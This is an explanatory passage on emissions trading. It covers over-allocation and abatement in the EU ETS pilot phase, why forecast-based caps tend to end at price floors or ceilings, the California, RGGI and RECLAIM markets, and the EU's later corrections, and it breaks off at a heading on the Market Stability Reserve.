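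Hintermann uses the same formula in the other direction, from probability to price. He estimates the probability of a shortage of allowances from data on the weather and electricity use, then checks whether it predicts the price. Daily emissions figures do not exist, so he starts with daily electricity consumption in 20 countries and subtracts nuclear power and the hydropower that rainfall would supply. Fossil fuels have to supply the rest. He uses past patterns to calculate how much fossil power Europe would probably need until the end of 2007 and how uncertain that figure was. The chance of a shortage depends on how large the expected surplus is compared with this uncertainty.

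An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce both the plateau at €15 and the slide. Suppose that at the end of April 2006 traders expect a final surplus of 80 million allowances, with a standard deviation (the typical forecast error) of 105 million. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a shortage is 22%. Each missing allowance would cost €60, so the price is 22% of that, or a little over €13. The price stays well above zero even though a surplus is likely, because 20 months of weather and fuel prices could still cause a shortage.

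By the end of March 2007, only nine months are left. If monthly fluctuations are independent, the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the remaining time, to about 70 million. The same expected surplus now gives a 13% chance of a shortage and a price just under €8. The real price was already near zero, so the shorter time left explains only part of the fall. Traders must also have expected a larger surplus or grown more certain of it. If they expected the eventual surplus of 168 million, the chance of a shortage drops below 1% and the price to about 50 cents. Gas had become cheaper relative to coal during 2006 and temperatures were unusual, which researchers cited by Alberola and Chevallier think made it easier to cut emissions.

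Hintermann's model fits the prices of 2006 and 2007 well. A simpler model, with one average price before the crash and another after it, misses most of the daily movement, and Hintermann's model accounts for 81% of what the simpler one misses. His model also implies that in April 2006 traders raised their estimate of the allowances available to power companies by 81 to 116 million, which is close to the real surplus for 2005 of 89 million. In a more flexible version, which fits even better, traders' uncertainty about future emissions drops after the crash to about a quarter of what the electricity and rainfall data would justify. Hintermann tentatively suggests that they became too confident after seeing one year of data.

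The fit is less impressive than it looks because the model contains a jump at the date of the crash and Hintermann chose several of its values to suit the data. The model also starts in January 2006, so it does not test why the price had climbed to more than €20. It reproduces the prices without any abatement, but that does not show there was none. Hintermann thinks some probably took place, especially while allowances were expensive.

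## Telling over-allocation from real emission cuts

Plants ended 2005 with about 80 million more allowances than they needed, and three things could have produced that surplus. Governments may have issued allowances for more CO2 than the plants would have emitted without the scheme. Companies may have cut their emissions because CO2 had a price. Or mild weather, weak sales or plenty of rain for hydropower may have made emissions unexpectedly low that year.

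In an invented example, a government expects its plants to emit 100 tonnes without the scheme and issues 98 allowances. The winter is mild, so business-as-usual emissions turn out to be only 95 tonnes, and companies cut another 4 tonnes because of the price. They emit 91 tonnes and have 7 allowances left over:

surplus = (allowances − expected business as usual) + (expected − actual business as usual) + abatement = −2 + 5 + 4 = 7.

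The government planned a small shortage, but the weather reduced emissions enough to turn it into a surplus, and abatement then made the surplus larger. A scheme that cuts emissions can therefore end with more spare allowances than one that does nothing. Public records show only the 98 allowances, the 91 tonnes emitted and perhaps the forecast of 100, but not the 95 tonnes that would have been emitted without abatement, which nobody can observe.

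Whether this government over-allocated depends on the definition. Ellerman and Buchner distinguish two. Under the strict one, a government over-allocates if it issues more allowances than are needed to cover business-as-usual emissions. Under the looser one, which many critics seem to have in mind, a cap can force companies to cut emissions and still count as over-allocation because it isn't ambitious enough. If a critic wants a 5% cut and the cap requires 2%, the other 3% is over-allocation. Ellerman and Buchner prefer the strict definition because everyone can agree that a cap above business-as-usual emissions is too high, whereas the looser one depends on how much each critic wants to cut.

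Even the strict definition doesn't separate bad planning from luck. The government in the example planned a shortage but issued 3 allowances too many. Ellerman and Buchner point out that if a plant counts as over-allocated because it produced less than expected, then a plant that produced more than expected must count as under-allocated.

### The net ratio

Ellerman and Buchner look for over-allocation in the way a country's surplus is distributed among its plants. Under a reasonably tight cap, some plants have allowances to spare and others have too few. If almost every plant has some to spare, the government probably issued too many. For a country with an overall surplus, they calculate

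net ratio = overall surplus ÷ sum of the surpluses at all plants that had one.

For a country with an overall shortage, the ratio is minus that shortage divided by the sum of the shortages at its individual plants. The ratio therefore runs from −1 to +1.

In Lithuania, 90 plants had a combined surplus of 6,906,631 allowances in 2005, and only three plants were short, by a total of 7,046. Dividing the net surplus of 6,899,585 by the combined surplus gives a ratio of +1.0. In the UK, 348 plants had a combined shortage of 50.9 million allowances, while 344 had a combined surplus of 14.5 million. Dividing the net shortage of 36.4 million by the combined shortage gives a ratio of −0.72, with the minus sign indicating a shortage.

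The ratios of other countries follow from Ellerman and Buchner's plant data in the same way.

| 2005 | Allowances (millions) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Surplus or shortage (millions) | Net ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +6.9 | +1.0 |
| Czech Republic | 96.9 | 82.5 | +14.5 | +0.99 |
| Denmark | 37.3 | 26.5 | +10.8 | +0.99 |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | +19.1 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | +20.9 | +0.45 |
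| Spain | 172.1 | 182.9 | −10.8 | −0.31 |
| Italy | 215.8 | 225.3 | −9.5 | −0.34 |
| UK | 206.0 | 242.5 | −36.4 | −0.72 |

The ratio can be misleading, as it is for Denmark. The Danish government issued 40% of its three-year total in the first year, which inflated the surplus for 2005. If it had issued equal amounts each year, Danish plants would still have had about 4.6 million allowances to spare. Some of that surplus was luck, because Ellerman and Joskow note that conditions for hydropower in Scandinavia were unusually good in 2005, which lowered emissions. Finland also had a large surplus, partly because a strike stopped its pulp and paper industry for two months.

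The ratio also doesn't measure how large a surplus is. A country scores +1.0 if every plant has exactly one spare allowance, and also if the government issued exactly the business-as-usual amount and every plant then cut emissions by 5%. A high ratio is a reason to suspect over-allocation, but Ellerman and Buchner accept that evidence of abatement or unusual conditions can overturn that suspicion.

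Ellerman and Buchner set the threshold for over-allocation at +0.6. Eleven countries, with 71% of all allowances, fall below it. The other twelve had a combined surplus of about 5% of the EU total, so they conclude that over-allocation may have been as much as 100 million allowances. This estimate assumes that none of the surplus in those twelve countries came from abatement or luck. It also leaves out Germany. Lowering the threshold to +0.4 would include Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden and add 30 million allowances.

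The figure of 100 million is higher than the EU's overall surplus because it doesn't subtract the shortages in countries such as the UK and Spain. The overall surplus was about 4% of the allowances plants had received. It excludes the allowances that governments were still holding back for new plants and auctions. Adding one year's share of these, about 85 million, raises the surplus to 8%. Governments were due to release most of the reserved allowances before the end of 2007, so they mattered for the price even though no plant had them in 2005.

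### How much companies cut

To estimate abatement, Ellerman and Buchner had to work out what plants would have emitted in 2005 without the scheme. They started from the baselines that companies had submitted for the national plans, which total 2,078 million tonnes a year and roughly reflect emissions in 2002. By 2005, the EU's economy had grown by almost 6%. Emissions usually grow more slowly than the economy because CO2 per euro of output falls over time, but since 2000 that decline had slowed from 2.7% a year to 0.8%.

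Ellerman and Buchner therefore assumed that business-as-usual emissions had grown by 1 to 2% a year, which puts them between 2,140 and 2,210 million tonnes in 2005. Plants emitted about 2,010 million tonnes, so companies appear to have cut 130 to 200 million. Calculating each country separately gives total business-as-usual emissions of 2,150 million tonnes and a cut of 144 million, or 6.7%.

The country figures show an apparent cut of 12.1% in Eastern Europe and only 5.4% in the west, even though eastern companies had less experience of markets and most could not yet deliver allowances to a buyer. Ellerman and Buchner think it more likely that eastern companies had exaggerated their baselines more than western ones had, rather than made larger real cuts.

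They then estimated that the baselines would have to be exaggerated by 12% in the east and 5% in the west, or 6.4% overall, for abatement to disappear. Lowering the total baseline by 6.4% gives 1,946 million tonnes. With the same growth of 3.5%, business-as-usual emissions in 2005 come to 2,014 million tonnes, and the estimated cut shrinks from 144 million tonnes to less than 8 million. Each percentage point of exaggeration removes about 21 million tonnes of apparent abatement.

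Ellerman and Buchner consider an average bias of 6% unlikely, though they expect errors of that size at individual plants. An average bias of 6% doesn't seem far-fetched, given that older plant records could differ from the companies' submissions by up to 20%. They suggest that halving the abatement estimate to about 70 million tonnes would be reasonable but arbitrary, and settle on a range of 50 to 200 million. Even the low end would mean abatement accounted for more than half of the surplus of 80 million. After the 2006 data came out, they narrowed their estimate to between 50 and 100 million tonnes a year.

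Delarue and colleagues estimated abatement without relying on the companies' submissions, by simulating how Europe's power stations would run at the actual fuel prices and electricity demand of those years. Ellerman and Joskow cite the resulting estimates of 88 million tonnes in 2005 and 59 million in 2006, with the largest cuts in Germany, where companies replaced some coal with gas and imported cleaner electricity. Delarue and colleagues also report lower estimates of 34 to 64 million tonnes in 2005 and 19 to 35 million in 2006. A simulation shows what would have been profitable for companies, and real companies with long-term fuel contracts may have cut less. Still, these results make it hard to believe that there was no abatement.

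### Two answers from the same research

*Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (Di Maria, Anderson and Convery, 2009) also avoids using the companies' baselines. It uses emissions figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and matches Eurostat's industries as closely as possible to those in the trading system. Its model predicts a country's emissions from its previous year's emissions, the output of its factories and power stations, electricity prices, temperature and rainfall. Because the industries don't match exactly, the paper scales each prediction by the ratio of verified emissions to Eurostat's figure.

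Anderson, Di Maria and Convery illustrate the method with Austria in slides of the same title. For 2005, the model predicts emissions of 35.16 million tonnes in Eurostat's categories. Verified emissions were 93.7% of Eurostat's figure, so they scale the prediction by that ratio to get business-as-usual emissions of 32.96 million tonnes for the plants in the trading system. The government had issued 32.41 million allowances, about 0.55 million fewer, which they count as under-allocation. The plants emitted 33.37 million tonnes, 0.41 million more than the business-as-usual estimate, and they call this excess emissions inflation.

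Emissions inflation here means that plants actually emitted more than they would have without the scheme, not that they exaggerated their reports. Companies may have done this hoping to get more free allowances in the second phase. But the model's estimate of 0.41 million tonnes is only 1.2% of Austria's emissions, and a model of this kind could easily be wrong by that much.

The working paper found more emissions inflation than abatement over the three years, so it concluded that the scheme had slightly raised emissions. The journal version, by Anderson and Di Maria (2011), reached the opposite conclusion.

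| 2005 to 2007, millions of allowances or tonnes | Di Maria and colleagues, 2009 | Anderson and Di Maria, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Over-allocation | 376 | 280 |
| Abatement | 107 | 247 |
| Emissions inflation | 119 | 73 |
| Net effect on emissions | +12 | −174 |

Allowances and verified emissions are recorded, so the change must come mainly from the estimate of business-as-usual emissions. The working paper estimated these at 6,089 million tonnes over the three years, compared with verified emissions of 6,101 million. If the verified total stayed the same, a net cut of 174 million tonnes would require business-as-usual emissions of about 6,275 million, only 3% above the working paper's estimate.

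That 3% also determines whether the EU as a whole over-allocated by the strict definition. Governments gave plants 6,247 million allowances, which is 158 million more than the lower estimate of business-as-usual emissions and 28 million fewer than the higher one. The EU therefore over-allocated if the lower estimate is right, and just avoided it if the higher one is. The 2011 paper's figure of 280 million over-allocated allowances doesn't contradict this, because it covers only the countries that issued too many and leaves out those that issued too few.

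The separate totals for abatement and inflation are less reliable than the difference between them. Even if the scheme had no effect, random errors in the model would appear as abatement where its prediction was too high and as inflation where it was too low. Over 25 countries, the two totals would be about equal. The working paper's totals of 107 and 119 million tonnes are roughly consistent with this. However, its estimate of abatement fell from 47 million tonnes in 2005 to 24 million in 2007, while inflation rose from 16 to 67 million. We would expect the same pattern if companies had responded to the price, since allowances were almost worthless by 2007.

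Other research supports a modest net cut. In *The Impact of the EU ETS on Regulated Firms*, Martin, Muûls and Wagner review studies of the first phase and put Anderson and Di Maria's result at 2.8% of emissions. They also report that Ellerman and colleagues used national emissions reports to the United Nations to estimate a cut of close to 210 million tonnes, or 3%, over the three years. The two results imply cuts of roughly 60 to 70 million tonnes a year, near the bottom of Ellerman and Buchner's first range.

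Manufacturers probably contributed little to the real emission cuts. Martin and colleagues cite interviews with managers at five industrial companies in Poland and Belgium, who attributed their lower emissions to the economy and saw little reason to cut more because they had too many allowances. In a survey of more than 300 firms in four countries between 2006 and 2008, a third did not know what it would cost them to cut emissions, so they could hardly have compared that cost with the carbon price. Power companies were better able to cut emissions and had more reason to do so.

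### Whether the first phase failed

Ellerman and Joskow argue that the first phase should not be judged by its net emission cut of about 3%, though that is a poor result for a climate policy. In their view, the phase was a trial run for the Kyoto years from 2008, and the EU never intended it to cut emissions much. Its purpose was to set up registries, monitoring, verification and a working market, and to give companies practice in using them.

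The EU carbon market was set up quickly. The Commission proposed it in October 2001, little more than three years before trading began, and had to bring 25 countries into it. The American sulphur dioxide market, under one national government, started almost six years after it was first proposed. In September 2001 the newsletter *Carbon Market Analyst* called a European start by 2005 "a low-probability scenario". Yet the market had a single EU-wide price from the first day, and trading grew from about 10 million allowances a month in early 2005 to around 100 million two years later.

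The defence is strongest on data. Before 2005 nobody knew what the covered plants emitted, and by the autumn of 2006 verified figures were available for about 10,000 of them. The slack cap did not prevent this, because plants have to report their emissions whether or not allowances are scarce. The Commission could then use the 2005 figures to set the second cap.

Companies got no practice in cutting emissions during the year when allowances were almost worthless. Some electricity customers also paid more because of a shortage of allowances that turned out not to exist. Ellerman and Joskow cite research by Jos Sijm and colleagues, who estimated that power companies in four countries passed on 40 to 70% of the CO2 cost in wholesale electricity prices in the first seven months of 2005. The companies had received most of their allowances for free, but using an allowance meant giving up the chance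 to sell it, so they charged for it as they would for fuel.

Calling the first phase a trial could also excuse almost any result, unless one asks what would have counted as failure. A failed trial would have had registries that didn't work, reports nobody could trust or companies that ignored the rules. Apart from the late registries in Eastern Europe, the system avoided these problems. The first phase mostly succeeded as a trial, even though its cap did very little.

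### Cuts at low prices

Abatement also lowers the allowance price, so the near-zero price of 2007 does not prove that the scheme failed. *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) tested whether the scheme cut emissions in later years, when allowances were often cheap.

Bayer and Aklin estimated what the sectors covered by the EU's emissions trading scheme would have emitted without it. They used data from before the scheme to work out how emissions in the covered sectors were related to emissions in other sectors, then projected the former from what happened in the latter. From 2008 to 2016, the covered sectors emitted 11.5% less than this projection (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 16.9%), a reduction of about 1.2 billion tonnes. Allowances cost only about €5 for much of that time. Bayer and Aklin suggest that companies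 expected the EU to keep the scheme and tighten it, so they invested in cleaner production before the price rose. But the effect becomes clearly different from zero only around 2008, so the study offers little evidence of cuts in the first phase.

Bogachev and Venmans (2026), in *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions*, object that sectors outside the scheme are a poor guide to how industry's emissions would have changed without it. If European factories lost business to China, for instance, their emissions would fall for reasons unrelated to carbon trading. They instead compare plants in the scheme in France, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK with plants outside it that had similar emissions. They find that the scheme reduced emissions by about 12% in 2008 to 2012, 18% in 2013 to 2020 and 41% in 2021 to 2023. The 18% is the best evidence of cuts at low prices, because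 allowances cost less than €10 from the start of 2012 to the start of 2018. The 41% is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21 to 57%, and comes from years when allowances were no longer cheap. Because the comparison starts from average emissions in 2003 to 2007, all three figures leave out any cuts companies had already made in the first phase.

Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2020) do cover the first phase in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, a study of almost 4,000 French manufacturers. They used the rule that brings a combustion unit into the scheme if its capacity is at least 20 megawatts. A factory with one 30-megawatt boiler is covered, while a factory with two 15-megawatt boilers is not, although the two may otherwise be much alike. From 2008 to 2012, covered firms cut their emissions by 8 to 12% relative to similar firms outside the scheme, without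 reducing production or buying more carbon-intensive inputs from elsewhere. The study found no cut in the first phase, 2005 to 2007. The later journal version raises the average cut to 14 to 16%.

That result fits the country-level estimates for the first phase if power companies made most of the early cuts. The later cuts at low prices are weak evidence about 2007, because companies could not save cheap allowances for a tighter cap until 2008.

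## Why caps based on forecasts often turn out too loose or too tight

The cuts governments planned for 2005 to 2007 were smaller than the likely error in their forecasts, so even honest governments could have set a cap that was too loose. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, 2019) argues that other carbon markets probably have the same problem, because nobody can forecast business-as-usual emissions accurately and the cuts companies would make at a politically acceptable price are small compared with the likely error. The price then tends to end at the lowest or highest level the government allows.

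In an invented example, forecasters expect business-as-usual emissions of 100 units, with a standard deviation of 8 and errors that follow a bell curve. The government sets a cap of 97. At the highest price it will tolerate, companies would cut at most 4 units. There is about a 35% chance that business-as-usual emissions turn out below 97, in which case no cuts are needed and the price is zero. There is about a 45% chance that they turn out above 101, in which case even 4 units of cuts are too few and the price rises to the limit. The price settles at the cost of the last cut needed, as in the textbook market, only if they fall between 97 and 101, which has a probability of about 20%.

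| Cap | Price ends at zero | Price ends in between | Price ends at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 73% | 14% | 13% |
| 97 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| 90 | 11% | 12% | 77% |

Raising or lowering the cap mostly makes one extreme price less likely and the other more likely. Wherever the cap is set, the chance of a price in between is no better than 20%, because 4 units of affordable cuts cover only a narrow part of the bell curve. For a 50% chance, companies would need almost 11 units of affordable cuts, or forecasters would have to reduce the standard deviation from 8 to 3.

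The EU's first phase was similar to this example. Ellerman and Buchner later estimated abatement at about 2.5 to 5% of emissions, which is again small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts.

While the period is still running, the price can look normal even when it is likely to end very high or very low, because it is an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the limit in the example is €50 and the cost of cuts rises steadily up to it. Traders who know the odds should then pay about €27 at the start, although the chance that the price ends between €20 and €35 is only about 6%. The €15 that first-phase allowances cost in the summer of 2006 was probably also an average of mostly extreme outcomes.

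### California's odds

California's carbon market opened in 2013 with lower and upper limits on the price. The state does not sell allowances at auction below a minimum price, which was $10.50 in 2013 and rises every year. If the price reaches $40 to $50 (these triggers also rise), the state releases allowances from a reserve of 122 million. In total, it created about 2.5 billion allowances for the eight years to 2020.

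In a 2018 draft paper, Borenstein and colleagues estimated how likely each price was, using only data up to 2010, which the state had before the market opened. They built a statistical model of the things that drive emissions, such as the size of the economy, the miles people drive and the price of gasoline, and used it to simulate 1,000 possible futures. Total business-as-usual emissions over the eight years averaged 2,463 million tonnes across these futures, with a standard deviation of 183 million.

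They then subtracted reductions that would happen regardless of the allowance price. Some come from other climate policies, such as fuel-economy standards and a quota for renewable electricity. Others lower reported emissions more than actual emissions. For instance, an importer of electricity can sign a contract with a cleaner power station in another state while its old, dirtier supplier sells to someone else. Together these reductions averaged about 320 million tonnes.

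In the last step, Borenstein and colleagues estimated that the price itself would lead households and companies to cut emissions by 18 million tonnes if it stayed at the minimum and by 54 million if it rose to the ceiling. Raising the price from the minimum to the ceiling would therefore remove only about 35 million more tonnes, a fifth of the standard deviation.

Combining the three steps gave a 95.1% chance that the price would end at or very near the minimum, a 0.9% chance that it would end between the minimum and the first trigger, and a 4% chance that it would be high enough for the state to release reserve allowances.

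Most of the 95% reflects a cap that was too loose. But Borenstein and colleagues also ran the calculation for every cap from 2,000 to 3,000 million tonnes, and even the best one gave only an 8.1% chance of a price in between. Removing the other climate policies from the calculation, so that more of the emissions cuts depended on the price, raised the chance under the actual cap from 0.9% to 8.3%.

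Prices in the first five years fit the estimate, with auctions through the end of 2017 closing on average 67 cents above the minimum. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Borenstein and colleagues knew those prices when they wrote the draft, although they kept them out of the model. The model is also based on only 21 years of data. Still, its forecast for 2015 was reasonable. It predicted 352 million tonnes, with a 90% range of 316 to 390 million, and actual emissions were 340 million.

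California later extended the market to 2030 with a much tighter cap. For the extended market, Borenstein and colleagues estimate a 46% chance that the price will end at the minimum, 34% at the ceiling and 20% in between. Vert Martin and Pineau (2024) are more pessimistic about the cap. In the subtitle of *Overallocation in the California-Québec carbon market*, they call it "non-constraining" until 2030.

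The result is less certain outside California. Borenstein and colleagues did not model other markets in detail, and they acknowledge that many regions can cut more than California at $20 to $60 a tonne by replacing coal with gas or renewables. But they expect the uncertainty about emissions to be larger still.

### A forecast for the EU's second phase

Researchers at Cambridge and the consultancy ICF had examined the same problem in the EU while governments were drawing up their plans for the second phase. *Emission projections 2008-2012 versus NAPs II* (Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues, 2006) compared the proposed allowances with 24 projections of emissions, which combined four paths for fuel prices, three rates of economic growth and two models of industry outside the power sector. Unlike the forecasters of 2004, the researchers could start from verified emissions.

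Governments proposed to issue about 2,180 million allowances a year, although plants had emitted only about 2,010 million tonnes in 2005. Plants joining the system explain some of the gap, but not most of it. Neuhoff and colleagues put the chance of a "dead market", in which emissions stay below the cap even without a carbon price, at 15% in one part of their paper and 20% in another. Companies could also use credits from projects that cut emissions abroad. With 100 million of these credits a year, supply exceeded demand in half of the projections without a carbon price and in 80% of those that assumed a price of €20, so a €20 price was unlikely to last.

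Verified data gave the projections a better starting point, but they still differed widely. Projected emissions rose or fell by 3% if annual economic growth was 0.75 percentage points higher or lower. Replacing one model of industry with the other lowered them by another 3%. At a carbon price of €20, power companies were projected to cut 156 million tonnes a year if fuel was cheap but only 37 million if it was expensive, probably because gas then cost too much for them to give up coal.

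The 15% is only a rough probability, since it depends on which scenarios the researchers chose and how they weighted them. The scenarios also covered too narrow a range. Every economy kept growing even in the low-growth ones, so no scenario resembled the recession that began in 2008.

Neuhoff and colleagues suggested that governments auction 10% of the allowances, the most that EU law allowed, and refuse to sell below a common minimum price. If emissions turned out low, companies would buy fewer allowances at auction, which would automatically shrink the surplus. The auctions would offer about 200 million allowances a year, which they thought was enough to cover the uncertainty in their projections.

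### A price floor in the northeastern United States

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), which caps CO2 from power stations in several northeastern US states, has had a minimum auction price since its first auction in 2008. RGGI soon needed that minimum because it had a surplus of allowances. Ramseur (2013), in *The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*, traces the surplus to a 2005 forecast. The states set the 2009 cap at 188 million short tons, about 4% above average emissions in 2000 to 2002, because they expected emissions to grow to roughly that level.

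Emissions instead fell by 36% between 2005 and 2011. The recession explains only part of this, since electricity sales fell by just 5%. The region's fuel mix changed more, with coal and oil falling from 32% of its electricity in 2005 to 12% in 2011 and natural gas rising from 25% to 39%. Emissions averaged 126 million tons a year from 2009 to 2011 (Navarro, 2012, *Emissions Fell Under Cap and Trade Program, Report Says*). That was a third below the cap, whereas EU emissions in 2005 were 4% below the EU's cap.

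Yet RGGI allowances never became worthless. Companies could bank them for later years, and the states set a minimum price of $1.86, which had risen to $1.98 by 2013. Every auction from June 2010 to December 2012 closed at exactly the minimum. About 40% of the allowances offered went unsold, and the states permanently retired most of these. The minimum price removed part of the surplus without anyone having to agree on a new forecast.

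A floor of this kind works only where governments sell a large share of the allowances. RGGI states auctioned 89% of theirs. In the EU's first phase, governments gave away nearly all the allowances, so a minimum auction price would have made almost no difference.

The level of the floor also matters. At $2 a ton, a power company that produces a megawatt-hour from gas instead of coal saves little more than a dollar in allowances. Ramseur compares the price to a carbon tax, and at this level the tax was very small. The price may have had its main effect through the revenue it raised, over $1.2 billion by early 2013, because the states put most of the money into energy efficiency and renewable energy.

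When the states reviewed the scheme, they found "a significant excess supply of allowances" and proposed a cap of 91 million tons for 2014 (RGGI, 2013). That was 45% below the old cap and close to the 92 million tons that plants had emitted in 2012, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. The states also planned to lower later caps to offset the allowances companies had already banked. In case the new cap proved too tight, they created a reserve of extra allowances to sell once the price reached $4.

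Buyers took the entire 2014 reserve in that year's first auction, and the price settled at $4, up from the minimum only 15 months earlier. A political decision caused the change, not a surprise in emissions, so it doesn't directly confirm the argument of Borenstein and colleagues. But it does show how little room there was between too many allowances and too few. By 2015 emissions were below the cap again, by 6.3% before the deductions for banked allowances, according to the Acadia Center (2016), an environmental group.

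### Why caps tend to be loose

According to the Carbon Offset Guide's *What is an Allowance?*, most cap-and-trade systems have had too many allowances, whereas random errors would produce about as many tight caps as loose ones.

Political pressure is one likely reason. A company that is short of allowances knows exactly what the shortage costs it, while the harm from a surplus is spread over everyone. The clearest example comes from Los Angeles, where the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) has capped nitrogen and sulfur oxides from large plants since 1994. South Coast AQMD's *RECLAIM* (2007), a later review by the regional air regulator, acknowledges that the regulator deliberately issued more credits (its term for allowances) than plants needed at first, because Southern California was in a recession and it did not want to lock in low production. It let each plant base its allocation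 on a peak year and correct old emission reports if this increased the allocation.

The result was looser than the regulator had intended. Plants left 37% of their credits unused in the first year and 28% in the second, so they had received 59% and 39% more than they needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found no economic analysis that would justify such a margin. In its 2002 evaluation of RECLAIM, the agency notes that the regional economy had grown by only about 13% since the program began.

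Some caps are loose because of forecasting errors rather than politics. RGGI's designers aimed to set the cap at the level of emissions they expected, but their forecast was too high. Neuhoff and colleagues observe that models had often predicted growth in emissions that never came, perhaps because modelers underestimate how quickly technology and habits change. New climate policies can also loosen a cap, since a subsidy for wind power lowers emissions under a cap that the government may have fixed years before. Forecasting errors and politics are hard to separate, because a government under pressure from industry can choose the forecast with the most growth.

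Loose caps may also be more common in the record because governments are quick to relax tight ones. RECLAIM is also an example of this.

### From surplus to shortage in Los Angeles

RECLAIM's cap fell every year, and the regulator expected credits to become scarce after five or six years. Until then they were cheap, generally costing between $1,500 and $3,000 per ton of nitrogen oxides from 1997 to 1999. Companies could not save credits for later years, so they gained little by cutting emissions early. By 1998 they were installing pollution controls at about 20% of the rate the regulator had projected, according to EPA.

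The cap fell to the level of actual emissions at about the time of California's electricity crisis. In the summer of 2000, a drought in the Northwest reduced the supply of hydropower, so power companies ran old, inefficient boilers and needed far more credits than they had planned for. New pollution controls can take two or three years to install, so companies that were short mostly had to buy credits. Credits for the year 2000 had sold for an average of $4,284 a ton in 1999. In 2000 they sold for more than $45,000, and a few trades reached $90,000. Power companies could pass the added cost on to their customers, but many manufacturers could not.

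In May 2001 the regulator took power stations out of the market and let them pay a fee for emissions their credits didn't cover. Emissions under the program exceeded the cap in 2000 and 2001.

The early surplus made the shortage worse. South Coast AQMD thinks cheap credits probably removed much of the pressure on companies to install controls. It doubts that they were the only reason power stations delayed, because the owners knew they would soon have to sell the plants and did not want to pay for new equipment first. But the surplus made it easier for them to wait. An older rule that RECLAIM replaced would have required them to install the equipment by 2000.

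In the earlier example's terms, companies had fewer than 4 units of affordable cuts available when emissions jumped, because they had not prepared any. South Coast AQMD recommends that future schemes consider requiring companies to submit five- or ten-year plans for reducing emissions, since a high price may come too late for equipment that takes years to build.

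## How the EU corrected the surplus: verified data, banking and the Market Stability Reserve

The EU has corrected its carbon cap several times since 2006, first with better data and later with a rule that adjusts the supply of allowances automatically. The first correction came quickly because governments had to submit their plans for 2008 to 2012 by the end of June 2006, a few weeks after the price collapse. The Commission could now compare those plans with verified emissions for 2005.

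In November 2006 the Commission explained how it would calculate the highest total it would accept from each country:

maximum = verified 2005 emissions × expected economic growth × expected change in emissions per euro of output + emissions from newly covered plants.

In an invented example, a country's plants emitted 100 million tonnes in 2005. Forecasters expect its economy to grow by 20% by 2010 and its emissions per euro of output to fall by 18%, so the maximum is 100 × 1.20 × 0.82, or 98.4 million allowances a year. The formula still relied on forecasts, but the Commission used the same model for every country. The starting figure also no longer depended on companies' accounts of their past emissions.

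The Commission cut the plans of the 27 member states, including new members Bulgaria and Romania, by about 10%, to 2.08 billion allowances a year. Poland requested 284.6 million a year, almost as many as it had proposed in 2004, and was allowed 208.5 million, close to the 203 million tonnes that Polish plants had emitted in 2005. Estonia got about half of what it requested.

Poland and Estonia sued, and in 2009 an EU court annulled both decisions because the law allowed the Commission to reject a plan but not to replace a government's data and forecasts with its own. Poland nevertheless settled for 208.5 million the following year. Verified data had shown which plans were too generous, but the Commission had less power to act on that data than it had assumed.

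In 2013 the EU replaced national plans with a single cap, so no government could protect its own industry by issuing more allowances. The cap started at 2.08 billion allowances and fell by about 38 million a year. Power companies had to buy most of their allowances at auction. Factories still received many for free, but EU-wide benchmarks based on the most efficient plants determined how many. A factory could no longer gain from an inflated record of past emissions, although a high record of past production still helped.

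The new cap shared one weakness with the old ones. Lawmakers based its starting level on the second-phase totals and adopted it in April 2009, when nobody knew how long the recession would last.

### Why a surplus returned

Emissions from the covered plants fell by more than 11% in 2009, but governments had already fixed the number of allowances up to 2012. Steel and cement makers produced much less than expected and kept the free allowances they no longer needed.

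Companies could also hand in international credits from projects abroad, such as a wind farm in China, instead of allowances. Governments had set a limit on these credits before the recession. Credits were cheaper, so companies used them and saved their allowances. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) reports that companies entered 2013 with 1.75 billion unused allowances and had been able to use about 1.1 billion credits in the five years before. Subtracting the credits leaves a surplus of about 650 million. Without credits, the true figure would probably have been lower still, because a higher carbon price would have led companies to cut emissions more. Companies used another 497 million credits from 2013 to 2020.

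The surplus at the start of 2013 was ten times the 168 million allowances left over from the first phase. The price fell from almost €30 in mid-2008 to less than €3 in April 2013, but it never came close to the few cents of 2007. Companies could bank second-phase allowances without limit, so a spare allowance was still worth whatever it might save its owner later:

price today = expected future price ÷ (1 + required yearly return)^years.

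Suppose traders in 2012 expect allowances to be scarce in ten years and to cost €30 by then. If they want a return of 10% a year, they will pay €30 ÷ 1.1^10, or about €11.60. If they also think there is only a 50% chance that the EU will keep the cap tight enough, they will pay about €5.80. These numbers are invented, but they show how allowances can still sell for a few euros when there is a surplus of almost a year's emissions.

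But banking also carried the second phase's error forward. The 1.75 billion allowances remained valid, and companies could use them in any later year to emit more than that year's cap.

### Postponed auctions

The Commission's first response was to propose withholding 900 million allowances from the auctions of 2013 to 2015 and selling them by 2020. Parliament rejected this in April 2013, when the price fell below €3, and accepted an amended version that July. Because of the delay, the cuts began in 2014, a year later than planned. The EU auctioned 400 million fewer allowances that year, 300 million fewer in 2015 and 200 million fewer in 2016, and intended to sell the withheld allowances in 2019 and 2020.

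Postponing auctions does not change the total number of allowances. A company that expects 900 million more to arrive in 2019 can use its banked allowances until then, so it has little reason to pay much more in 2014. The delay raises the price much only if companies plan a few years ahead at most, or if they suspect that the allowances will never return to the market. The price rose to about €8 by the end of 2015 but was near €4 again in September 2016.

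The suspicion was justified. *Decision (EU) 2015/1814* (European Parliament and Council, 2015) moved the 900 million allowances into a new Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in January 2019. According to Budín (2026), in *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*, allowances cost well below €10 when the EU decided to set up the reserve in 2015, and it wanted a price high enough to make companies invest in cleaner production.

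### The reserve's rules

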